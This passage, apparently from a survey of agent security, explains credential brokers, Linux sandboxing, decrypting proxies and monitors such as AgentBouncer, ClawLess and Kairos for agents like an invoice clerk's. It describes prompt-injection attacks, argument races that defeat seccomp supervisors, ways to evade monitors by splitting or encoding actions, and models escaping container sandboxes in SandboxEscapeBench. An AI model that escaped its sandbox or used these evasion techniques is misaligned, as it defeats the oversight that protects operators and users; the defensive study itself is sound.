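CapSeal doesn't need a person to approve every use. The agent requests a *capability*, a permission for one type of operation within stated limits, and receives a handle that works only in its own session. To make a payment, it submits the handle with the details. The broker written by Jin and colleagues then makes these checks:

1. It finds the session and the capability.
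2. It checks a sequence number, a single-use number and a timestamp, to reject copies of earlier requests.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked the capability, and that it hasn't expired or used up its quota.
4. It evaluates the company's policy.
5. It applies the limits for this type of operation.
6. If every check passes, it adds the secret, carries out the operation and writes a log entry.

For web requests, the limits cover the method, host, path, size and headers, and the broker rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies. It also checks the body against a schema. A schema for the bank could list the permitted account numbers, which would stop the payment to the attacker that the placeholder rule could not. But the schema language CapSeal uses can't express a limit such as €500, so the policy would have to enforce that.

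CapSeal is stricter with SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Its broker logs in and runs the command itself. If the broker instead kept the private key and only gave the agent signatures for logging in, the agent could use them for logins and commands that nobody intended. CapSeal's broker also restricts the host, the user, the start of the command and the number of arguments, and compares the server's key with one recorded in advance. Jin and colleagues print a test request in which the field for the recorded key contains only `ssh-ed25519`, the name of a key type. If that is the full value, it doesn't identify a particular server.

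When prompts told the agent to reveal its web API key, two baseline systems leaked it in every trial and CapSeal never did. No system leaked an SSH key. The tests of unauthorised use did not separate CapSeal from the baselines, because none of them allowed any. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command.

### Sovereign Execution Broker: checks at the moment of change

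He and Yu designed their broker for agents that manage cloud systems. A separate admission service reviews each proposal and signs a certificate for one exact change. In their example, an agent asks to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The admission service approves, but someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent uses the certificate.

When the agent submits the change, the broker makes eight checks:

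1. The admission service's signature is valid.
2. The operation, target and parameters match the certificate. A request to open port 22 fails here.
3. The certificate is within its validity period.
4. The policy version is still the current one.
5. Nobody has revoked certificates of this age.
6. The relevant part of the live system still matches the evidence behind the approval.
7. Nobody has used the certificate's single-use number.
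8. The cloud platform, or a proxy that every such request must pass, can enforce all the limits.

The sixth check stops the firewall change. It compares the state E at approval with the live state S:

Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε

*Project* selects the facts relevant to this change, and ε is the permitted difference. With ε set to zero, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulation where other changes were also being made, including harmless ones such as an edited description. Operators therefore have to choose carefully which facts to compare.

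If all eight checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential for the change. The credential may permit opening any port on this firewall, because the cloud platform's permissions can't always specify the port. A proxy that the broker controls therefore compares the port and addresses with the certificate, then uses the credential itself rather than giving it to the agent.

In tests by He and Yu, the broker rejected all 1,000 faulty requests injected in each of nine scenarios, including altered requests, reused certificates and a changed network. Its checks were built to catch these faults. The security proof assumes that the cloud platform rejects changes from anyone but the broker, so an agent with a forgotten administrator key could still bypass the broker.

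The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to one on AWS, mostly to read the live state and mint the credential. The AWS figure may be inexact, since the paper lists the minting time as both 46.7 and 105.2 milliseconds. Either delay is acceptable for a firewall change.

### A hardware key for the agent

The *Agent Authenticator*, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, gives the agent something like its own passkey. A separate program keeps one private key for each service in the machine's secure hardware, which signs with the key but never releases it. The agent's harness supplies the service's address from the live connection. Planted text can't trick the agent into signing in to an attacker's fake bank site, because there is no key for that site's address.

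The clerk uses an ordinary passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. To make a payment, the agent's harness gets a random challenge from the bank. The authenticator checks the mandate and, if the mandate requires it, sends the clerk's phone a summary of the proposed action to approve. It then signs the challenge together with the bank's address and the proposed action. After verifying the signatures, the bank issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's hardware key.

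Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements. Based on an informal security analysis, Ganesan predicts that it would have blocked or contained five real incidents. The bank would have to accept mandates or connect through one of several existing standards. For services that support none of these options, the design uses a broker that stores conventional tokens.

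The hardware also can't identify which program is requesting a signature. The authenticator signs only for programs it has launched, but it checks this in software, and most desktop operating systems can't confirm the result. Ganesan suggests running agents in small virtual machines to separate them better.

### Harmful requests that the key permits

Keeping a credential secret from an agent doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan recounts, a malicious entry in a public project's issue tracker caused an agent to read private code repositories and publish their contents. The attacker never needed the agent's GitHub token, because the token already gave the agent access to all those repositories. A broker that attached the same token to the same requests would not have prevented the leak.

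The table shows what a thief could take from the clerk's agent under each design, and what happens if the agent follows the planted instruction.

| Design | What a thief gets from the agent | The €480 payment to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | A working bank token | Goes through |
| Placeholder | A useless string | Goes through |
| Token exchange, with the token given to the agent | A payment token valid for minutes | Goes through |
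| SUDP, with one approval per payment | Nothing that the bank accepts | Goes through if the clerk approves the displayed account |
| CapSeal | A handle tied to the agent's session | Stops if the schema lists only approved accounts |
| Sovereign Execution Broker | A certificate that only the broker accepts | Goes through if the admission service certified it |
| Agent Authenticator | A short-lived token that needs the agent's hardware key | Stops if the mandate lists only approved accounts |

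To fix this, the company could keep the credential secret and also check the payee, by putting a broker behind the tool gateway from the previous section. The gateway's Cedar rule would refuse payments to the attacker's account.

### The broker as a target

Bad configuration can undo a broker's protection. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes a free gateway by the company Tuskira, in which each agent presents a gateway key and a profile that lists its permitted tools. Unless the operator ties the key to a profile, the agent or anyone who steals the key can name any profile. The demonstration version also stores the text of model requests and replies, which may contain confidential documents, and its sample configuration allows connections to the host machine. Operators can fix these problems by binding each key to one profile, turning off the storage and removing the exceptions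 that allow host connections.

Even a well-configured broker gathers secrets that used to be spread over many laptops into one place. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that held companies' API keys for dozens of model providers. Posta reports that Hartman's draft cites this case and rates a compromise of the broker as critical. The draft requires the broker to have no command line, to have restricted network access, and to erase each credential after use.

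Posta also recommends *envelope encryption*. The broker encrypts each stored token with a data key, and a separate key-management service holds the master key that unlocks the data keys. Another component must authorise the service each time it unlocks one. Someone who copies the database gets only encrypted tokens, but an attacker who controls the running broker could still collect tokens as it uses them.

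SUDP has a similar weakness because its custodian decrypts the whole store for each operation. An attacker who reads the custodian's memory while it pays the invoice could take every secret in the store. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in hardware that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. A company could also limit the loss by giving the bank token its own custodian.

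## What can the operating system and the network proxy enforce?

A credential broker keeps the bank token away from the agent, but an agent that can run code can do harm without any token. A script could delete the invoice folder or send the supplier register to a stranger. Neither action would pass through a tool gateway, but the operating system has to carry out both and can refuse.

### Where every command ends up

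A program can't reach the disk or the network by itself. It has to ask the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, by making a *system call*, which is a numbered request with a few arguments. Suppose planted text gets the clerk's agent to write and run a script that leaks the supplier register. On Linux, the script's system calls would look roughly like this:

```
openat("/work/suppliers.csv", read only)       → file 3
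read(file 3, ...)
socket(...)                                    → connection 4
connect(connection 4, 203.0.113.7, port 443)
write(connection 4, ...)
```

Sending a file with an upload tool produces much the same system calls as sending it with a `curl` command, so a check on those calls doesn't need a list of every tool and command that can send a file.

Lists of forbidden commands are hard to get right. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a program in which a language model proposes ways around such lists and a sandbox tests whether they work. Of 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround.

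System calls also reveal harmful actions that a tool conceals. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as described and then deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file of group passwords. The tool call and reply both look normal, and the request to delete the file appears only among the system calls.

### What each Linux mechanism can decide on

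Linux offers several places to put a check, and they differ mainly in how much information is available there.

| Mechanism | Basis for a decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp filter | The number of the system call and arguments that are plain numbers | Can't read file names or network addresses |
| seccomp notification | Whatever a separate program can find out about the call | The arguments can change after inspection |
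| Landlock | Folder, network port and type of access | Can't tell one remote host from another |
| eBPF program on a security hook | The kernel's own record of the file, process or connection | Needs administrator rights and an immediate decision |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Each system call of the confined program | Slows programs that make many calls |
| MicroVM, such as Kata Containers | The disks and network links attached to the virtual machine | Can't tell apart operations inside the machine |

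A *seccomp filter* is a small program that the kernel runs whenever the confined program makes a system call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that a filter can examine the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers. When a program opens a file, the argument is a pointer to the file's name in memory. A filter can therefore block all file opening, but it can't single out `suppliers.csv`. The documentation warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is useful for removing system calls that the agent never needs, since each one could give an attacker a way to exploit a kernel bug.

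Landlock can restrict access to particular files, or at least particular folders. A program can use it to restrict itself and every program it starts afterwards, and nobody can lift the restrictions later (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The program doesn't need administrator rights to do this. For example, a harness could limit its command-line tool to reading `/work/invoices` and writing to `/tmp`, and any script the tool starts would have the same limits. Landlock can only add to the system's other access controls (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*), so a badly written rule can't open a file that those controls protect.

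Its network rules are much weaker for this purpose because they specify a port but not a destination. A rule that lets the agent reach the bank on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, also lets it reach the attacker's server.

Salaün recommends a best-effort approach to older kernels, in which a program drops any Landlock restriction that the running kernel doesn't support. In the sample code, a program on a kernel without Landlock runs unrestricted. That is sensible for a video player that uses Landlock as extra protection, but a harness that relies on Landlock to contain an agent should refuse to start. Landlock rules can also restrict less than expected in containers. Many containers assemble their files from layers with a system called OverlayFS, and a rule on one layer doesn't restrict the combined folder that programs use.

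The kernel also has *security hooks*, points in its code where it checks whether an operation is allowed. *LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how an administrator can attach small programs, written for a system called eBPF, to these hooks to set rules for the whole machine. This suits a company that manages its employees' laptops centrally. But the program runs inside the kernel and has to return a decision immediately, so it can't wait for the clerk or a language model to review the operation.

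An ordinary container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a single kernel bug may be enough for an agent to escape. User-space kernels and microVMs address this risk. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the agent and the real one. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Neither checks whether a permitted operation is harmful. If the operator gives the virtual machine write access to the invoice folder, the agent can delete every invoice in it.

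*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years for Docker, the best-known container system, and one for gVisor. Five of Docker's had severity scores above 9 out of 10. The comparison favours gVisor, although far more people have probably looked for flaws in Docker. Lu and colleagues consider virtual machines impractical in the cloud because deploying them requires high privileges. That seems too pessimistic, since Podala Narasimha gives a setting for Kata on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service.

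### Changing the arguments after the check

Seccomp notification looks ideal for a gateway. The kernel suspends a system call and passes it to a separate process, the *supervisor*, which can take its time and consult any rule, person or model. Unfortunately, a malicious program can exploit the wait:

1. The program asks to open a file whose name it has stored in memory as `/work/invoice.pdf`.
2. The kernel suspends the part of the program that made the call and notifies the supervisor.
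3. The supervisor reads the name from the program's memory and decides that the invoice is harmless.
4. Another part of the same program, which is still running, overwrites the name with `/home/clerk/passwords`.
5. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue.
6. The kernel reads the name from memory and opens the password file.

This is a check-to-use gap, and waiting for the supervisor's decision lengthens it. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore states that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should tell the kernel to continue only if some other control would stop a dangerous version of the call. A recent option restarts calls that a signal interrupted before the supervisor received them, but Linux kernel documentation warns that it doesn't close the gap either.

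A plain seccomp filter avoids the problem by ignoring everything in memory. Landlock and the security hooks check the file that the kernel has found, so changing the name in the program's memory afterwards has no effect. A user-space kernel can avoid the problem by reading the name once into its own memory and using that copy for both the check and the operation.

A supervisor can similarly copy the name, base its decision on the copy, open the file itself, and have the kernel place the open file in the suspended program, without ever running the original call. After each read of the program's memory, the supervisor still has to confirm that the call is waiting, because the program may have abandoned it and reused the memory. Its developers also have to write their own version of every system call it handles this way, which is a lot of work and leaves room for new bugs.

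### Why the kernel can't judge a payment

Suppose all these mechanisms work perfectly, and the clerk's agent pays €480 to the supplier. At the level of system calls, the payment consists of a connection to the bank and some encrypted data:

```
connect(connection 4, 198.51.100.20, port 443)
write(connection 4, (encrypted bytes))
```

If the agent pays the attacker instead, the system calls look the same because the account number is encrypted and the kernel doesn't have the key.

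The kernel can stop the agent from connecting to anything except the bank, which would prevent the leak of the supplier register. Podala Narasimha notes that numeric addresses are awkward to use in such rules because outside services change theirs. He recommends network rules that name the host, and no outside access at all for most sandboxes that run generated code. But restricting hosts would not stop the payment to the attacker in the invoice example, because the bank can pay the attacker's account and both payments go to the same permitted host.

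The same loss of meaning affects files. A program makes the same kind of call to delete an old draft as to delete the only copy of a signed contract. Checks at this level cover any program in any language, including one the agent has just written, but the company needs other information to tell what the program's actions mean for the business.

### Decrypting the traffic

An *egress proxy*, through which all the agent's outgoing traffic must pass, can recover some of that meaning by decrypting web requests. The difficulty is that TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, exists to keep out anyone between the program and the bank. A program accepts a connection only if the other side presents a certificate for the right name, signed by an authority that the program trusts. The operator therefore makes the proxy such an authority:

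1. The operator creates a signing key for the proxy and installs the matching certificate on the agent's machine as a trusted authority.
2. A rule in the operating system blocks outside connections that don't go through the proxy.
3. When the agent's program wants to reach `api.bank.example`, the proxy creates a certificate for that name, signs it and completes the connection in the bank's place.
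4. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the bank and verifies the bank's real certificate.
5. It reads the request, applies the company's rules and, if they allow it, sends the request on to the bank.

At the last step, the proxy has the host, the method, the full address and the body, which contains the account number. It can compare that number with the supplier register, as a tool gateway would, even if the request came from a script that the agent never declared. The same proxy can replace placeholder keys with real ones. According to Rashidi, a system called ceLLMate uses this level to control agents that operate a web browser. It checks web requests instead of clicks and keystrokes, because any change on a website has to reach the site's servers as a web request.

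Inspecting encrypted traffic requires a good deal of trust in the proxy. It handles, in readable form, every password, document and customer record that the agent sends or receives over the web. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust that key. Those machines also rely on the proxy to check websites' real certificates, so a bug in that check could let an impostor pose as a bank without any warning to the agent.

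Some programs will stop working when the proxy decrypts their traffic. An app that accepts only one certificate for its service will reject the proxy's, and a program with its own list of trusted authorities may not use the machine's list. Some services also require the client to prove its identity with a certificate, which the proxy can't do unless it has the client's key. An operator can exempt such connections from decryption, but then the proxy can read little more than their destination. Non-web traffic, such as database connections, also needs its own decoder.

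The proxy may be able to read a request but not interpret it. For a bank payment, it needs rules that identify `/payments` as the bank's payment address and `account` as the field for the payee. A tool gateway gets much of this information from the tool's name and schema. For an outside website without a documented interface, somebody would have to work out these details and keep them up to date.

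### AgentBouncer

AgentBouncer controls system calls, decrypts network traffic through a proxy, and uses a language model for the hard cases. Joos and Pradel designed it for coding agents, whose work is too varied for anyone to list in advance every file they might need.

It turns each system call and web request into an *access request* with an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. For the tool in their example, that would be `unlink("/etc/gshadow")`, the system call that deletes the file. AgentBouncer looks for an answer in this order:

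1. **Exact cache.** If the model has already decided on the same request during this task, that decision applies again.
2. **Fixed profile.** A list of 60 permissions covers routine operations, such as running standard system programs and reading shared libraries.
3. **Promotion cache.** When the model allows one file, it may also allow everything else in the same folder or a folder further up. After a test writes one temporary file, for example, it can write others nearby without a new decision.
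4. **Model.** If there is still no answer, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the access request.

The order matters because an earlier refusal of one file overrides a later permission for the whole folder. Both caches are emptied when the task ends.

The model judges whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, however necessary it seems, and allow a safe request that the task clearly needs. The less obvious the need, the more clearly safe the request must be. Coding agents often try things out, so a clearly safe request can pass before anyone knows whether it will be useful. Adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a terminal, may be fine if the task is to change the terminal's settings, but it is suspicious if the task is to update a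 project's documentation.

If an action is refused, the program gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and can continue, and the agent receives a note about the refusal. The operating system allows only local network connections and connections to the proxy, which submits each web request for the same kind of decision. For other protocols, the model gets only the destination host and port.

Joos and Pradel tested this with 85 attack goals, such as stealing data, deleting system files and opening a connection through which an attacker can control the machine. They delivered each goal in four ways, for 340 attacks, while the agent worked on real programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The attack came from a command planted in the task description (the most obvious way), a malicious tool, a harmful script already on the machine, or project code that attacks when the agent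 runs the project's tests.

AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59% (36 attacks). When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of the problems with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. The difference is about one problem in 85 and is probably due to chance. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of those calls failed, because most programs could run without the refused file.

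On average, the protection added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task. An unsupervised task took only about 60 seconds, so the delay is significant for a developer who is waiting, though minor for work that runs overnight. The caches and the fixed profile keep the added time and cost low by leaving few decisions to the model, which made about eight of the 28,167 in a typical task. If the model had made them all one after another, a task would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13.

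Without the model, the fixed profile stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the problems because the profile doesn't let it edit the project's files. An invoice agent's job is much more predictable than a coding agent's, so its operator could write a complete fixed list of allowed file accesses and wouldn't need a model to judge them.

### Monitors that act too early or too late

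Joos and Pradel tested several other defences against the same attacks. AgentSpec, described earlier, applies fixed rules to tool calls. Llama Guard, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Drift checks each tool call against a plan it makes from the user's request. AgentSentinel monitors operating system events and queries a language model about them.

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success rate | Problems solved without an attack |
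|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | The text at the start of the task | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | Each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and web requests, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% |

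Drift stopped none of the attacks by malicious tools, planted scripts or project code, because these attacks were not visible in the tool calls. It made the planted-script attacks worse by adding the script to its plan and then enforcing the plan. When Llama Guard checked every tool call, it stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only because it blocked most of the agent's work. AgentSpec blocked many attacks with a rule against running any Python, which also prevented the agent from testing its own code.

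AgentSentinel has much of the information that AgentBouncer has, but its model evaluates an event only after it has occurred. If the model flags the event, AgentSentinel kills the process responsible. In 24 attacks, the full damage had been done by then. In the example of the dishonest tool, AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion and killed the process, but `/etc/gshadow` was already gone. Another 37 attacks partly succeeded, for example by sending the attacker a shortened copy of the data. An attacker can exploit the delay by splitting an attack into steps that each need only one system call.

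AgentSentinel also couldn't read the address or body of web requests. In 100 attacks over the network, it classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times. AgentBouncer, which uses a decrypting proxy, did so twice. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost as AgentBouncer.

The comparison probably favors AgentBouncer slightly, because Joos and Pradel had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to an agent that works mainly through a command line. But a system that reads only tool calls could not detect a deletion hidden inside a tool, however well it was adapted.

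### Where AgentBouncer fails

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that look harmless by themselves, such as reading a system file that might contain sensitive information. In one data theft, the model usually let the program read a configuration file but stopped the theft by blocking every attempt to send the contents to an unfamiliar host. When the attacker's whole goal in the test was to read the file, there was no later step to block. Another approach, used by a system called Kairos, is to delay the decision until more of the agent's behaviour is visible.

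The model also lacks some of the information it needs to decide. Its input shows that a program is trying to write to `~/.bashrc` but not which line the program would add, and 5 of the 20 attacks that tried to plant malicious code there succeeded. Including the new text would help. Reusing cached decisions caused two failures. In one, the model allowed access to a harmless file in `/sys`, a folder of system information, and extended the permission to the whole folder, which included the file the attacker wanted.

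An attacker can also try to persuade the model. AgentBouncer doesn't show the model tool output, where planted text often appears, but does show it the task description and the agent's reasons. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks. AgentBouncer isn't a reference monitor by Anderson's standard, and Joos and Pradel don't claim a formal guarantee.

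A more serious concern is that AgentBouncer may be vulnerable to the race described above. It uses seccomp to pass system calls to its own process, and Joos and Pradel write that allowed calls then proceed as usual. They don't discuss what happens if the arguments change in the meantime. If the kernel rereads the file name from the tool's memory, a malicious tool could show AgentBouncer one name and delete a different file. AgentBouncer requires Linux 5.14, the version that added a way to hand over an open file and answer the call in one step, so it may already use the safer design for opening files. The test can't show whether AgentBouncer is vulnerable, because the attack goals came from an existing dataset and weren't designed to exploit the race.

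### ClawLess: rules with a formal meaning

Lu and colleagues take the opposite approach to the model in AgentBouncer. They assume that an agent will sooner or later become malicious and that it can mount sophisticated attacks, so they want rules that software can check for contradictions before the agent starts. Their system, ClawLess, describes everything on the machine as an *entity* e, such as a file, a process or a network connection. Programs belong to one of three *scopes*: the sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent, or the monitor that enforces the rules. P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has for entity e, chosen from

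{Read, Write, Append, Visible, NoExecute}

*Visible* means that the agent can refer to something without reading its contents, which is the only permission it gets for a credential. *NoExecute* is a prohibition that the model treats as a permission. Running a stranger's script hands control to that script, so a more trusted scope should have less freedom to do it. With the prohibition counted this way, one rule covers everything:

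P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

The sandbox can run a downloaded script that the agent can't run in its own scope, but the script still can't read any file that the agent can't read.

Rules can also depend on what has already happened. If e_f is a sensitive file and e_s a connection to the outside, ClawLess can require that

Read ∈ P(e_f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(e_s, Agent))

The box means "from now on". Once the agent has read the sensitive file at time t, it may no longer write to the outside connection. Before that, it can use the network freely.

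This would stop the clerk's agent from leaking the supplier register. It would also stop the agent from paying anyone after looking up an account number there, because the rule doesn't distinguish a payment from a leak when both are writes to a connection. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, the agent couldn't continue its work. The operator would have to exempt the model provider and the bank, and would then need a decrypting proxy or a tool gateway to control what the agent sends them.

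Before the agent runs, a *solver* checks the configuration against the policies. A solver is a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If a developer has given the agent permission to run downloaded scripts itself, the solver reports that this conflicts with the policies. ClawLess then translates the permissions into rules for system calls. Some calls need more than one permission. For example, `sendfile` copies a file straight to a connection, so the agent needs Read for the file and Write for the connection.

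ClawLess enforces the rules by running the agent on a user-space kernel and attaching an eBPF program to the point where each system call begins. The program uses the call's number to jump to a small routine that checks that call's arguments. Operators can replace a routine while the agent is running.

ClawLess's formal checking is stronger than its enforcement. The solver can show that a configuration agrees with the policies, but it doesn't verify the translation into system calls or the eBPF routines. Lu and colleagues don't explain how ClawLess stops a call that breaks a rule. They attach their program to a *tracepoint*, which exists for observing the kernel. A program there can't simply return a refusal, as one on a security hook can. It also runs before the kernel has copied file names out of the agent's memory, so the race could recur. Lu and colleagues report no tests of security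 or speed.

### Attacks on the boundary itself

An agent may also escape its sandbox. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test that puts agents in containers with deliberately introduced weaknesses, such as excessive privileges and known kernel flaws. Capable models found and exploited these weaknesses, which were of known kinds that also occur in real systems. In 2024, a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers in many agent sandboxes, gave a specially prepared container access to the host machine's files.

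At the 2026 hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor. The rules required an attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and to cross a security boundary during common use. They excluded talking the model into a bad answer and attacking agents whose users had switched off the permission checks. Contestants exploited Cursor in two separate entries, and one flaw in how Codex handled its input earned $40,000. Several of the attacks on Codex and Claude Code used flaws already reported to the makers.

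Another flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, shows why the boundary should enclose the whole agent. A malicious repository could steal data, including the user's Anthropic API key, while Claude Code was loading it and before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. A sandbox around the agent's shell commands wouldn't help at that stage, because the agent program itself reads the files and uses the network. A proxy that carries the agent program's own traffic, and forwards it only to hosts on a fixed list, could have blocked the key from being sent to an attacker's server.

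## Can a decision wait until more of the agent's behaviour is visible?

Most of the gateways described so far decide about an action as soon as the agent proposes it, when a harmless step and the start of an attack can look the same. Suppose a developer, Alice, asks a coding agent to set up a project, and the agent finds a setup guide on the web that recommends a *commit hook*, a script that the version-control program Git runs whenever someone records a change to the project. Many teams use such hooks to check the formatting of their code, so a gateway that refuses every hook from an outside guide will block ordinary work. But if an attacker wrote the guide, the hook could also send Alice's private keys to the attacker's server. If the gateway allows the hook, the script will stay in the project and run with every later commit, even if some other check stops the first theft.

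Reading the hook before it runs may not reveal what it will do, as with any script. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system, Kairos, that can hold an action as well as allow or block it. The agent continues as if the held action had happened, and Kairos decides whether to allow it when there is more evidence.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program if the program then tries to send a message.

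Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Once a run of the program has broken a safety property, nothing the program does later can repair it. Write P(σ) if the run σ obeys the rule, and σ′ ≤ σ if σ′ is a beginning of σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite σ′ ≤ σ such that ¬P(τ) for every τ ≥ σ′

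Under some sensible rules, a later action can correct an earlier violation. Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the clerk's agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The payment alone breaks the rule, but the payment and the entry together obey it. If a halting monitor allows the payment, the agent may stop before writing the entry, but if the monitor halts the agent, it may block a legitimate payment that the agent would have recorded.

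*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress actions and insert them later. Such a monitor could hold the payment until the agent writes the ledger entry, then release both in their original order. If the agent never writes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same authors, proves that these monitors can enforce strictly more than safety properties, even for programs that run forever.

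This advantage exists only if the program can continue without an immediate result. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must let each action of a valid run through before considering the next. If the program can take any actions in any order, these monitors can enforce only safety properties, even though they can suppress and insert actions. In the ledger example, if the agent needed the bank's transaction number for the entry, the monitor would have to release the payment or give the agent something to use in place of the number.

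### How Kairos holds an effect

Kairos runs the agent in a microVM. The project folder, the network and the agent's terminal are the only ways out, and the monitor controls all of them from the host machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as file operations or web requests. Kairos therefore works with unmodified closed-source agents.

For each effect, the monitor chooses one of three outcomes: release, refuse or defer. It handles a deferred effect in different ways, depending on what the agent needs next:

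- **File changes.** Kairos applies the change to a copy-on-write layer, so the agent's later commands find the new file while the real project folder stays the same. If the decision is to release, Kairos merges the change into the real folder.
- **Requests that change something.** A decrypting proxy keeps the request and returns a stand-in reply to the agent. This works when the agent needs only a confirmation that the request succeeded.
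- **Requests that fetch something.** The agent can't continue without the content, so Kairos has to decide before it sends the request.

After a deferral, the agent's next steps may depend on the staged file or the stand-in reply. Kairos holds these steps and the deferred effect as one group, an arrangement known as *speculative execution*. The prototype can keep only one such group open. It must settle the group before it holds another doubtful effect, sends a request that changes something, or lets content based on a stand-in reply leave the machine. It must also settle the group when the task ends.

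If the isolation works and the agent has no other way out, no effect can leave before the monitor releases it, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. But Kairos treats traffic to the company that runs the agent's language model as internal and lets it pass, so the guarantee also depends on that company not cooperating with the attacker.

Refusing a staged change leaves no trace outside the machine, but the agent's context may still contain a success reply. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Kairos can't cut back the context of an agent whose internals it can't access, so it sends the agent a notice that the effect did not happen and the rest of the task still stands.

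### Matching values to trusted sources

The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Given the record σ of everything so far, the monitor decides about an effect e as follows:

```
refuse    if an explicit rule forbids e
release   if every value in G(e) matches a value in T,
          and sensitivity(e) ≤ clearance(e)
defer     otherwise
```

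G(e) contains the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, a web address or a command. T contains the values the agent has received from trusted sources, starting with the user's request. T grows when the agent reads a trusted source, but nothing the agent writes can add to it. The text of an email can come from an untrusted document without causing a deferral, as long as the recipient's address doesn't come from one. The last condition compares the most sensitive data in the effect with what its destination is allowed to receive.

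Kairos treats two values as matching if they are the same apart from spaces and capitalization. If the agent rewrites a trusted value, the match fails and Kairos defers an effect that it could have released. A failed match is more dangerous for sensitive data, because Kairos searches outgoing effects for pieces of sensitive files and won't find a private key that the agent has encoded. Hempel and colleagues assume that agents under attack don't disguise values on purpose. This assumption is generous, since an attacker can use planted text to instruct the agent to encode the key. The encoded key would still need a trusted destination to avoid deferral, such as a public discussion page that the user mentioned in the request.

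For the €480 payment, this works much like FORGE's origin rule. If the policy treats the supplier register as trusted and the agent has read the supplier's entry, Kairos releases a payment to the real account. It defers a payment to the attacker's account, whereas FORGE would refuse it.

But waiting provides little new evidence here. The agent's next step is to email the supplier a confirmation, which looks the same whichever account receives the money, and Kairos must settle the payment before sending the email. The relevant evidence, that the account number came from the invoice, was available from the start. Deferral is more useful for something like a script, whose purpose becomes clear when it runs.

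### The planted commit hook

Hempel and colleagues use the commit hook as their main example. With a little detail filled in, it goes like this:

1. Alice's agent reads the attacker's guide and writes the hook. Kairos can't trace the instruction to a trusted source, so it defers the write and puts the hook in the staged copy.
2. The agent continues with the setup and makes a commit. Git finds the hook in the copy and runs it.
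3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker. A rule in the policy forbids this, and Kairos refuses the request.
4. Kairos passes the deferred write to an *oracle*, which can be a person, another rule engine or a language model. The oracle receives Alice's request, the origin of the hook and a record of what happened next, including the attempt to send the key.
5. The oracle refuses the hook. Kairos discards the staged change and notifies the agent.

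A hook that only checked formatting would have run without incident, and the oracle could have released it.

An attacker who knows about Kairos could write a hook that does nothing harmful for the first week. The decision can't wait past the end of the task, and by then the oracle would have only the script's text and a record of one harmless run. Kairos could still stop the theft a week later if the hook runs inside the microVM, but not if Alice runs Git on her own machine.

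### What the tests found

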